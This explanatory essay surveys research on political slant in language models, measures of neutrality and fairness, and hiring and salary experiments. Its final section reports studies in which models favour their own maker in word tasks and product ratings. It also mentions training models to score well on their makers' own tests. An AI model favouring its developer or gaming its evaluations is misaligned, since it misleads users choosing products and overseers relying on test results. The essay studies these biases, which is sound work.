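In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) used members of the public as graders instead of a model. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and had 10,007 Americans compare pairs of answers for slant, which produced 180,126 judgements. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, gives the example of a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which answered that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness" without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Readers judged the answer left-leaning.

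On 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. They saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times as strong as in Google's, and the second strongest in xAI's. On average, they couldn't distinguish the Google and DeepSeek models from neutral. Republicans saw more slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw a left-leaning slant in models from seven of the eight companies. The Democrats' perceptions are more persuasive evidence because people are usually slow to notice a slant toward their own side.

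Perceived slant can differ from actual slant because, as Hall accepts, readers may call an accurate answer biased when they dislike the facts. He and his colleagues reduced this problem by choosing mostly questions about competing values, which facts alone can't settle. They also found that a short instruction to be neutral made answers seem less slanted and made Republicans modestly more interested in using the models. Some of the slant readers noticed was therefore a default that a company could change with a short instruction, at least for questions this direct.

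In June 2026, The Washington Post asked six leading models political questions and checked whether they gave the left's arguments, the right's or both. GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, and DeepSeek's model also leaned strongly left. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) also reports that ChatGPT's arguments leaned overwhelmingly left.

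Grok and Gab's Arya, both marketed as alternatives to liberal chatbots, leaned left more often than not. Arya's result is surprising because it gave conservative answers to Brookings' quizzes. The versions tested may have differed, but Röttger and colleagues' work would also predict this result, because a model that picks conservative options from a list can still answer differently in its own words.

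### Writing tasks on Swedish politics

Political slant can show in the texts people ask chatbots to write. Before Sweden's September 2026 election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as blog posts, speeches and policy briefs (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026). They worded each combination in neutral, favourable and unfavourable ways and gave every version to six models, making 148,302 attempts in total. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort the texts into five positions, from wholly for the proposal to wholly against it, or mark them as refusals.

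The researchers scored each text from +2 (wholly in favour) to −2 (wholly against) and averaged the scores. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, for example, Grok wrote 11 texts wholly in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against. Its average is (22 + 1 − 17 − 40) / 74, or −0.46, whereas the other five models averaged +0.83.

With the neutral wording, GPT wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals, Gemini on 43, Claude on 31 and Grok on 9. Grok also took different sides from the others on migration, crime and gender. It scored +1.22 on making health and school staff report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged −0.03. It was also more favourable to prison sentences for children than the others were.

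Part of Grok's difference from the other models could come from the wording of the prompts. Some of the supposedly neutral prompts ask the model to argue why Sweden should do something, which already favours the proposal. No model wrote mostly opposing text on any of the 107 proposals. Grok took a proposal's side more readily than the other models, so it would look conservative on any proposal conservatives had drafted. The third-gender result counts against this explanation, because Grok opposed a proposal that conservatives also oppose. Its texts were also further from the Left Party's positions than any other model's, and closer to those of the nationalist Sweden Democrats. Grok therefore probably does differ from the other models, though the size of the gap on individual proposals is less certain.

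The study gives weaker evidence about parties. All six models came out closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. Being closest to a party on this scale also doesn't show that a model favours it. The parties' positions are scored as −2, −1, +1 or +2, so a model that wrote perfectly balanced text on everything would appear closest to whichever party held the mildest views.

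A model graded these texts too, and the researchers published before two human coders had finished a planned check. The researchers also sent each request without any earlier conversation. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma points out that regular users bring their history with them. Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest that this history could change the answers a great deal.

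### The sources that chatbots cite

OpenAI left web search out of its test because separate systems find and select the sources. But chatbots often search the web to answer questions about a current election, and the sources they use can introduce slant. In September 2026, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of 168 election answers from seven chatbots. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one site that looked like a local newspaper but had partisan ties, and that only one answer mentioned those ties.

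Counting answers that cite at least one partisan source is a strict standard when answers have long lists of sources. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study of 151,872 election answers with 1,571,181 citations, or about ten each. If an answer cites ten pages and each has an independent 6% chance of being partisan, there is a 46% chance that at least one is partisan. NewsGuard's result is therefore compatible with chatbots drawing mostly on ordinary sources. Citing a partisan site also doesn't make an answer slanted, since the chatbot may have taken only a date from it. The missing label is the more serious fault, because readers can't discount a source whose backers they don't know about. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in saying so, as it sells such labels.

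Forum AI had experts judge 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. This figure and OpenAI's 0.01% measure different things. Forum AI's is a share of election answers, and an answer could fail without being slanted. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, and Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* also counts a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet as a flaw. The 90% figure therefore doesn't show how many answers leaned toward a party.

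### Why the results conflict

Four of the tests covered models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, and the three companies' results differ in how consistent they are.

| Test | Task | GPT | Grok | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Help with mirrored requests | 89% even-handed | 96% even-handed | 97% even-handed |
| Westwood and colleagues, 2025 | Answer US policy questions | Most left-leaning | Second most left-leaning | Least slanted |
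| The Washington Post, 2026 | Answer political questions | Most left-leaning | Left more often than not | Both sides in 93% of answers |
| Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026 | Write texts on Swedish proposals | Balanced on 77 of 107 | Balanced on 9 of 107, conservative on some topics | Balanced on 43 of 107 |

Gemini did well in all three American tests. GPT's results vary most, probably in part because the tests use different types of task. A model can write equally good essays for and against letting sixteen-year-olds vote, as Anthropic's test requires, and still lean left when asked the question directly. Balanced essays matter more to someone who wants help with a speech, while an undecided voter has more reason to care about the direct answer.

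Results also depend on the country. Bruinsma and colleagues note that a similar test in the United States found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. A text that sounds left-wing in Texas may sound centrist in Stockholm, and a choice between two parties will show a lean that disappears when there are eight. Even neighbouring countries can give different results when the task changes. In Denmark, researchers asked chatbots whom to vote for and found that all the most popular ones tended to favour certain parties (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*, 2026). The Swedish team, which asked for pieces of writing, found no clear favourite.

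The tests also cover different topics and model versions. Grok stood apart in Sweden on migration, crime and gender, so a test mainly about tax and housing could have missed the difference. The companies released new models between these tests, and researchers who use a model through a developer service may not get the system prompt that app users get. A claim that "ChatGPT leans left" is therefore incomplete without the version, the country and the kind of request.

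### Companies that grade their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote the questions, defined bias and supplied the grading model for tests of their own products. A grading model may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. A company can also train its models to do well on its own test without improving them elsewhere, and OpenAI says it built its questions for training as well as testing. Anthropic trains Claude toward written character traits about even-handedness and then measures even-handedness, so a good score partly shows that the training worked as intended.

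Anthropic has good replies to the worry about favouritism. Its own models didn't come first, and scores from the GPT-5 grader correlated with those from the Claude grader at 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It also published its questions and grading instructions so that others can rerun the test or change it. Outside researchers built 3,240 new pairs from Anthropic's categories for an experiment described in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026). OpenAI published examples and a simplified version of its grading instructions, so readers can criticise the method but can't repeat it exactly. It also reported that charged liberal questions affected its models most, which a company interested only in publicity might have left out.

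These replies don't fully answer the worry about definitions, since another grader that follows the same instructions will apply the same idea of bias. The replies also assume that models can recognise slant, and the evidence for that is weak. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content and only 2.0% of far-right content. Sorting news articles is harder than comparing two essays side by side, so a grader may do better on mirrored pairs, but a company should show that its grader does.

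Outside testers have weaknesses too. NewsGuard has labels to sell, a newspaper can choose questions that will make a good story, and Hall says that large surveys of readers cost too much to repeat regularly. But outside testers don't share the companies' interest in a good score. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall argues that until better tools exist, technology executives will in effect decide the ideological direction of their models. Testing would be more convincing if outsiders wrote fresh questions for each new model, kept them secret until the test was over, and had people from both parties check a sample of the grader's decisions.

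## Neutrality measured by approval from both sides

The person who designs a test for slant normally decides what counts as slant. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025), a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposes leaving that decision to the people who disagree. He wants a chatbot to answer a controversial question so that as many people as possible on each side would say the answer fairly includes their view, with the same share of each side saying so. He calls this maximum equal approval.

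Supporters and opponents of votes at sixteen, for example, would read the same answer about the voting age and say whether it represented their view fairly among others. They could approve an answer they wouldn't have written themselves. Stray took the idea from Wikipedia, whose editors try to word articles so that all the major participants in a dispute agree that the text presents their views accurately.

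He illustrates it with the question of whether the war in Gaza is a genocide. A small Llama model gave him one answer that leaned towards no, one that leaned towards yes and one that listed arguments for both. He expects the third to come closest to neutral, but thinks even the best possible answer might get only 20% approval from each side. People with strong views tend to see careful, balanced coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect.

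### The Pareto frontier and the formula

Equal approval isn't enough on its own, because two sides can dislike an answer equally. Stray and colleagues therefore begin by discarding every answer that some other answer beats, meaning that the other answer pleases one side more and the other side at least as much. The answers that survive make up the Pareto frontier. Along the frontier, one side's approval can rise only if the other's falls. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

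neutral answer = the y in P that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

Here P is the frontier, y is an answer, and s₁(y) and s₂(y) are the two sides' approval scores for it.

Among all the answers a model could write, the gap should reach zero at exactly one point on the frontier. Small edits change approval only slightly, so as answers move from favouring one side to favouring the other, both sides should approve equally at some point. There can't be two such points. If one answer scores 0.6 with both sides and another scores 0.7 with both, the second beats the first, so the first is not on the frontier.

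Researchers can test only a few answers, though, so the way they measure the gap can matter. Suppose one answer scores 0.50 with one side and 0.52 with the other, while a second answer scores 0.70 and 0.51. Neither answer scores higher with both sides. The formula selects the first because its gap is smaller, although the second scores far higher with one side and only slightly lower with the other. A rule that maximises the lower of the two scores would select the second. Stray and colleagues tried that rule and one based on ratios, and their results barely changed.

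### Reasons from political theory and mediation

The proposal draws on three philosophers. John Stuart Mill wanted people to meet opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form", which favours answers that make a real case for each side. Jürgen Habermas held that everyone should be able to take part in political debate on an equal footing. Nobody behind John Rawls's veil of ignorance would have a reason to favour either side. These ideas are good reasons to treat the sides alike, but they don't obviously support measuring fairness by approval. Mill wanted people to hear opposing arguments partly because those arguments might be true, and someone behind the veil might prefer the most accurate answer to the best-liked one.

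The argument for approval comes mainly from mediation, where neutrality is a way of keeping both sides' trust. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) relies on neutrality in war zones, and its *Neutral intermediary* describes how not taking sides helps staff reach people on all sides of the front lines. In *Interview with Nils Melzer*, one of its directors says that this neutrality is a professional stance that the work requires, not "an expression of moral indifference". Stray similarly argues that equal approval of a chatbot rests on the equal dignity of the people who hold the views and doesn't imply that the views are equally good.

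But Kydd (2003), which Stray and colleagues cite for the link between neutrality and trust, argues that neutrality can make a mediator less credible. It recounts how, after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, an American envoy warned General Galtieri that Britain would fight if there was no settlement. The warning was true, but Galtieri didn't believe it. Harvard University's *Which side are you on?* (2002) quotes Kydd's explanation that an unbiased mediator who only wants to prevent a war has a strong incentive to give such warnings even when they are false. A warning is more believable from a mediator who favors the side being warned.

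A chatbot explaining the voting age has less reason to exaggerate than a mediator trying to stop a war. But Kydd's argument still means that people may not trust a neutral source, so researchers have to ask them whether they do.

### The PARETO study

Stray and colleagues measured neutrality by approval from both sides in 2026 and released the results as a dataset called PARETO. They chose 20 issues that divide Americans and defined two sides on each with a survey question, such as whether abortion should be legal or illegal in all or most cases. Their 200 prompts, ten per issue, range from neutral questions to strongly charged ones, and almost all come from Reddit posts.

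Each prompt received eight answers, 1,600 in total. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, one for each side and one balanced. It made the balanced answer by condensing the two one-sided answers into paragraphs of equal length and adding an opening and a closing that took no side. The researchers varied which side came first.

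The 7,434 US participants each stated their position on four issues, read one answer about each and rated it on seven statements, which produced 208,152 ratings. They didn't know which model had written each answer. The main statement was "I approve of this AI response", which the researchers scored from 0 for strong disagreement to 1 for strong agreement. The table gives the average scores over all 20 issues. Its last column is the average of the lower of the two sides' scores on each issue.

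| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Lower score on each issue, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
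| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

On these averages, Grok's default answer and the balanced answer both have a gap of 0.01 between the two sides' approval. But both sides rate the balanced answer 0.08 higher, so Grok's is not on the frontier. GPT's default answer is on the frontier because liberals rate it slightly higher than the balanced answer, but its gap of 0.12 is too large for it to be the neutral answer. On individual issues, the balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 and was the neutral answer for 12. Grok's default answer was on the frontier for only one issue.

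Grok also looks even partly because its scores are averaged across issues. If the lower of its two scores on each issue averaged 0.56, and the two scores averaged 0.60 and 0.61 overall, the higher must have averaged about 0.65. The average gap on a single issue was therefore about 0.09, compared with about 0.03 for the balanced answer. Grok leaned towards the liberal side on abortion and universal basic income and towards the conservative side on deportation and taxing the wealthy, and these leans largely cancelled out. A model can thus look neutral overall while being slanted on most of the questions people ask it.

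The other four models' default answers were more popular with liberals on average, but most were more popular with the conservative side on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech. Answers to charged prompts received lower approval than answers to neutral ones, as in OpenAI's own test.

Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides, which is encouraging. The score is an average level of agreement, not the percentage of people who approved. Neither agreeing nor disagreeing counts as 0.5 and agreeing counts as 0.75, so an average of 0.60 is closer to indifference than to agreement.

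Approval was on average less than 10% lower for balanced answers than for one-sided ones, but it was 26% lower among conservatives on abortion and 14% lower among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these large drops to people disapproving of any mention of the other side. One participant wrote of a balanced answer about school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Agreement that the answer was fair was at most 2% lower on average for balanced answers. Many people apparently recognise an answer as fair even when they would have preferred one that agreed with them.

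The researchers used quotas to balance liberals and conservatives in their sample, which was American, mostly female and fairly young. They switched off the models' reasoning, removed formatting and kept answers to about 150 words. The scores are therefore better evidence about types of answer than about what users of each company's app would see.

### Truth and blandness

Both sides can approve of a wrong answer. If supporters and opponents of voting at sixteen both believed that no country allows it, neither would mark down an answer that said so, even though Austria does. Stray and colleagues reply that most real controversies involve values as well as facts, and that many disputes about facts are really about which sources to trust. They also expect each side to object to misleading arguments from the other, which would make the neutral answer more accurate.

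Requiring approval from both sides could catch a falsehood that helps one side, because the other side has a motive to spot it. It's less likely to catch errors that both sides share or that neither can recognise. The study can't settle the matter, because it covered only questions of value and didn't check whether the best-liked answers were the most accurate. *Politically Neutral AI* (Stray, 2025), a research plan from June 2025, had proposed testing factual questions, asking readers about the quality of the evidence and measuring whether answers persuaded people towards better-supported views. Those experiments would address the objection much more directly.

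An answer might also win equal approval by saying very little. There is a precedent in American broadcasting. From 1949, the Fairness Doctrine required stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views, and according to the newsletter Free Systems, many people believe that it led broadcasters to avoid such issues. Maximum equal approval gives some protection against bland answers, because a bland answer stays on the frontier only until someone writes one that both sides like better.

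Participants gave the balanced answers an average of 0.75 or more across the seven statements in 42% of cases, compared with 37% for default answers. Merely inoffensive answers should have drawn lukewarm ratings. Participants strongly disliked the balanced answers in only 4% of cases. In those cases, about one complaint in five was that the answer was generic and one in ten was that it created false balance. However, the researchers didn't test refusals or deliberately empty answers, so it's unknown how well those would have scored.

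### Which sides count, and for how much

Someone has to decide which sides' approval counts. The study used two sides per issue, which is a simplification even for the voting age, since some people would prefer seventeen. Stray suggests that three to five groups may be the practical limit, and would choose them by how many people hold a view or how much it affects them, not by how interesting it is.

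Stray and colleagues point to a mathematical way of choosing the sides. If n people are divided into k sides, the method guarantees proportional representation to any group of at least n/k people whose views are similar enough. With 1,000 people and five sides, a group needs 200 members to be sure of a place. A repugnant view would therefore qualify if enough people held it, while a harmless view with few supporters, such as giving twelve-year-olds the vote, might not. Stray also warns that someone could plant text in the training data to make a view look more common than it is.

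Stray and colleagues defend including repugnant views by arguing that factions shut out of democratic politics are likely to attack democracy. They allow exceptions, such as incitement to imminent violence. Stray would let the context decide whether to include views with few supporters. He thinks a chatbot needn't mention the flat-earth theory whenever someone asks about the planet's shape, but should include the best arguments for it when the user believes it. That seems respectful, but the sides shown would then depend on the user's beliefs, so two people asking the same question could get different answers.

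Once the sides are chosen, their sizes don't matter under strict equality. Suppose 90% of people support a policy. One answer scores 0.80 with supporters and 0.50 with opponents, and another scores 0.62 with each. Across the whole population, the first averages 0.77 and the second 0.62, but the rule of maximum equal approval selects the second. Ordinary preference training, which pools everyone's ratings, would tend to favour the first.

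Stray and colleagues see the extra weight for small groups as an advantage, and say that anyone who disagrees could make approval proportional to each side's size instead. Equal approval seems the better default for a chatbot, because a majority that is somewhat less satisfied with an answer can still decide the policy by vote.

Critics of formal equality object that treating a strong side and a weak side alike preserves the strong side's advantage, as with the father and his quarrelling children. Mediators face the same difficulty. Gaffney writes in *Impartiality and Neutrality in Mediation* that a mediator who supports a weaker party risks losing both impartiality and neutrality. Stray and colleagues reply that less powerful groups are often smaller, and that equal approval already helps smaller groups. They add that favouring one side would drive the other away from a shared source, and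 that people often dispute which side is more powerful.

The reply about size doesn't always hold. In a dispute over rent controls, landlords may be fewer but more powerful than tenants, so equal approval would help the stronger side. The concern about driving people away is more convincing, at least for a chatbot meant to serve everyone. The study supports it only indirectly, by showing that people who approved of an answer were also more likely to trust the model and to say they would use it again.

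### Counting the perspectives in an answer

Another approach is to count how many reasonable views an answer represents. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls the ideal "Overton pluralism", after the Overton window, the range of views that people treat as acceptable in public debate. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned this into a score:

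coverage = views represented in the answer / views in the window

The participants held six views on gun control. An answer that represented two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33. If the score also weighted each view by how many people held it, the same answer would score about 0.66, because about two-thirds of participants held one of those two views.

The researchers asked 1,208 Americans to rate answers from eight models to 60 questions, and grouped participants by which of one another's statements they agreed with. A view counted as represented if the people who held it rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average for representing their perspective. The models' coverage of these views ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, and pooling all eight models' answers raised it only to 0.69.

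The pass mark partly explains why this looks much worse than the PARETO results. The balanced answer's 0.68 converts to about 3.7 on a scale of 1 to 5, and an average like that would fail the test for coverage. The conversion is only rough because the two studies asked different questions.

Across seven models, those with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted to readers in Westwood and colleagues' study, with a correlation of 0.41. With so few models, this could easily be chance, but a real link is plausible. A vague centrist answer may seem neutral while leaving out most views, and an answer that includes an unpopular view may seem biased for mentioning it.

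A model can also inflate its coverage by adding views until some of them match. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people actually support or regard as defensible. If people hold six views and an answer lists eight, of which four match, its coverage is 4/6, or 0.67, but its validity is 4/8, or 0.5. Approval scores partly account for padding without a separate measure, since readers can mark down an answer that is long or includes views they find absurd. Coverage is more useful for identifying whose views were left out, which an average over two large sides can hide.

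*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' answers with the range of claims people made in online discussions, and found that the models covered fewer of those claims once a user's own belief was known. A chatbot may therefore give a balanced account of the debate over the voting age to a user who hasn't stated an opinion, but a narrower one to a user who has.

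## Impartiality between people, and toward the company that made the model

A chatbot can treat people unequally even when politics doesn't come up. Suppose a bank has a language model read loan applications and flag the applicants who are likely to default. The applicants come from two groups, and the bank wants to treat both alike. "Alike" can mean at least three things, and the bank usually can't satisfy all of them at once.

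### Three measures of fairness

Equal selection rates, also called statistical parity, mean that the model flags the same share of each group. If it flags 30% of the men, it should flag 30% of the women.

Equal error rates mean that the model has the same false positive rate in both groups, and the same false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of reliable borrowers whom the model flags, and the false negative rate is the share of defaulters whom it passes.

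The bank may also want its risk scores to be calibrated, so that a score means the same thing for each group. Among applicants given a 70% risk, about 70% in each group should default. If the model simply flags applicants instead of scoring them, the equivalent requirement is predictive parity, which means that the same share of flagged applicants default in each group.

Now suppose each group has 100 applicants, and 50 in the first group and 20 in the second would default. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the people who would default, and 80% of its flags are correct.

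| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Defaulters flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Reliable borrowers flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of defaulters missed | 20% | 20% |
| Share of reliable borrowers flagged | 20% | 5% |
| Share of all applicants flagged | 50% | 20% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but a reliable borrower in the first group is four times as likely to be flagged as one in the second. The bank could try to lower the first group's false positive rate to 5% without missing more defaulters. The model would then flag only 2.5 reliable borrowers in that group on average, and 94% of its flags there would be correct, so flags would no longer be equally accurate in both groups. Equal selection rates would force errors even if the model could predict every case correctly. If it flagged 35 people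 in each group, it would have to leave at least 15 defaulters unflagged in the first and flag at least 15 reliable borrowers in the second.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group who default, PPV is the share of flags that are right, and FNR is the false negative rate. The model correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, and dividing by 1 − p gives the wrong flags as a share of the reliable borrowers. In the example, only p/(1 − p) differs between the groups. It is 1 in the first and 0.25 in the second, which explains the fourfold gap.

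Chouldechova worked this out to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were true. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a rating equally accurate for both groups had to produce unequal error rates.

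Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They required calibration in each group, the same average score for defaulters in both groups, and the same average score for reliable borrowers in both groups. Let y be the average score of a group's defaulters and x the average score of its reliable borrowers. Calibrated scores must average p across the whole group:

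p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

This rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups but p is not, the equation can hold for both only when y is 1 and x is 0, which means the model predicts every case perfectly. Otherwise, all three requirements can be met only if the groups have equal default rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal default rates. The result applies equally to a human loan officer.

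Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately don't say which requirement to give up, and the mathematics can't settle it. The choice depends largely on what a flag leads to. If it leads to a refused loan or a longer sentence, wrongly flagged people suffer most, which is a reason to equalise false positive rates. Chouldechova notes that some courts use risk scores to direct help to people. In those cases, the people the score misses have the stronger complaint. The default or reoffending rates may also be misleading. Reoffending data usually record arrests, so if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the recorded difference between the groups comes from policing.

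### Experiments that change only who the person seems to be

All of these fairness criteria except equal selection rates require knowing who defaulted, or who would have done the job well. Researchers who test chatbots with invented applicants don't have that information, so they usually test impartiality in Gert's sense, by changing who the applicant seems to be and keeping everything else the same.

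Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models using about 6,000 real job postings. They created 24,024 pairs of applicants with the same education, work history, age and gender, giving one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, answered "yes" 2.12 percentage points more often for applicants with White names than for those with Black names. An earlier field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points.

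Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Similarly, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models with complete gender results favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap on either test. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overcorrected the bias in the training text and then moved closer to neutral. This is plausible, but only one model in the study predates 2024.

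Names can also affect a model's answers even when its average gap is near zero. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. It chose the Black name in about 2,180 of those pairs and the White name in about 1,460, so its average gap was only 3 points. Even the most consistent of the later models gave different answers in 547 pairs. Some of these differences may be reactions to particular names rather than to race, but an applicant could still lose an interview because of a name.

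The results change again when models estimate pay. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) turned each of 2,484 anonymous résumés into twelve versions, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated salaries for these versions, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In both roles, all five models' estimates averaged 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. Differences by race were less consistent.

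However, besides changing the name, the researchers gave men descriptions such as "technical lead" and women descriptions such as "people manager". When they used the same descriptions for both on 300 résumés, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as the senior expert. The descriptions therefore accounted for much of the difference, and a recruiter could reasonably think that a technical lead earns more.

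The models Gao and colleagues tested favoured women, while those Keita and colleagues tested favoured men. Both results can be right, because the studies used mostly different models, and a model may select a woman for interview more readily while also predicting that she will earn less. That prediction may be accurate if it reflects what employers pay. But using it to set her salary helps keep the pay gap in place, as accurate records could preserve a disparity in Danks and London's healthcare example.

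Other experiments disagree too. Keita and colleagues review research in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. Karvonen and Marks found in 2025 that simple instructions against bias stopped working once they added realistic details about the job, and that interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. Hofmann and colleagues found in 2024 that models suggested less prestigious jobs for people whose text was in African American English. So a model that passes a test with swapped names may still treat people differently for how they write, and employers should test the model they use on the decision it will make.

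### Models that favour their own company

A model's maker usually has nothing to gain when the model compares résumés, but it does when a user asks which chatbot to buy or whether governments should regulate AI companies. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) tested whether models favour themselves and their makers. They gave a model a list of 16 words, such as "love", "peace", "war" and "terrible", and asked it to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each. A model that gave its own name to every good word and its rival's to every bad one scored 100%, and an even split scored 50%.

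On ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o scored 98% against Gemini. When the researchers repeated the test through OpenAI's service for developers, it scored 53%, probably because the website's system prompt tells the model that it is ChatGPT and the developer service has no such prompt. When the researchers added a line saying that it was ChatGPT, it scored 94%. When the line said that it was Gemini, it scored 0.2%, giving nearly every good word to Gemini. It did much the same for "Kingo", a model that the researchers had made up, when told that it was Kingo.

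The preference extended to companies. GPT-4o's score for favouring OpenAI over Google was 98% when it was told that it was ChatGPT and 10% when it was told that it was Gemini. The preference extended less reliably to chief executives. Even when told that it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave more of the good words to Google's Sundar Pichai than to OpenAI's Sam Altman. In January 2026, the researchers ran the test on openly available models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral. All four favoured their own names when told who they were, with scores from 64% to 99%.

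This word test forces a choice, as a political quiz does, but the researchers also asked for ratings that could affect a decision. They posed as a manager hiring someone who had praised one chatbot and dismissed another, as a software firm considering a security product built on one of them, and as a hospital considering a medical chatbot. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave significantly higher ratings to the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 tests, though the differences were mostly small. Told that it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated the safety of a medical chatbot at 4.77 out of 7 if GPT powered it and 4.61 if Gemini did. A gap that small could decide the choice only if the products were otherwise about equally good.

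Telling the models to be "neutral and unbiased" made little difference. GPT-4o's score on the word test fell from 94% to 84%, though it also refused to answer 65 times in 480. Gemini's stayed at 99%. In six of the rating tests, the models favoured the option linked to their assigned identity 66.1% of the time without the instruction and 64.9% with it. In Westwood and colleagues' study, a similar instruction made political answers seem less slanted to readers, so such instructions may reduce some kinds of partiality but not others.

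Lehr and colleagues argue that this rules out role-play, because a model playing a role would have switched to playing a neutral adviser. That doesn't seem to follow, since the prompt still told the model that it was ChatGPT, and a model could have learned from its training text that company assistants praise company products. The rating matters more than the reason for it to a hospital choosing a chatbot.

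The researchers also used old models in the main experiments, partly because these were easy to mislead about their identity. Evidence on newer models is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports an experiment in which models estimated the chance that an "AI bubble" would burst within five years, given a prompt that mentioned an investment in a particular AI company. The choice of company should hardly affect the answer. Three Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, with gaps of 2.3% to 6.5%. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more pessimistic when the company was Google.

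*Structured but Fragile* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok rated one another's cybersecurity strategies after researchers had swapped the labels. Across 108 comparisons, the models did not, on average, rate a strategy higher when it carried their own name. The sample is small, but the result suggests that self-preference varies by model and task, and that developers can probably avoid it.

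### The rule against having a stake

A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear that company's case, however honest she is. Nobody can inspect her motives, so owning the shares disqualifies her even if her verdict would be fair. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI developers. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, must put another person's interests first, and a conflict of interest breaches this duty of loyalty whether or not it does any harm. Correcting one bad behaviour does not remove a developer's conflict, because the developer keeps both its commercial interest and its control over the system.

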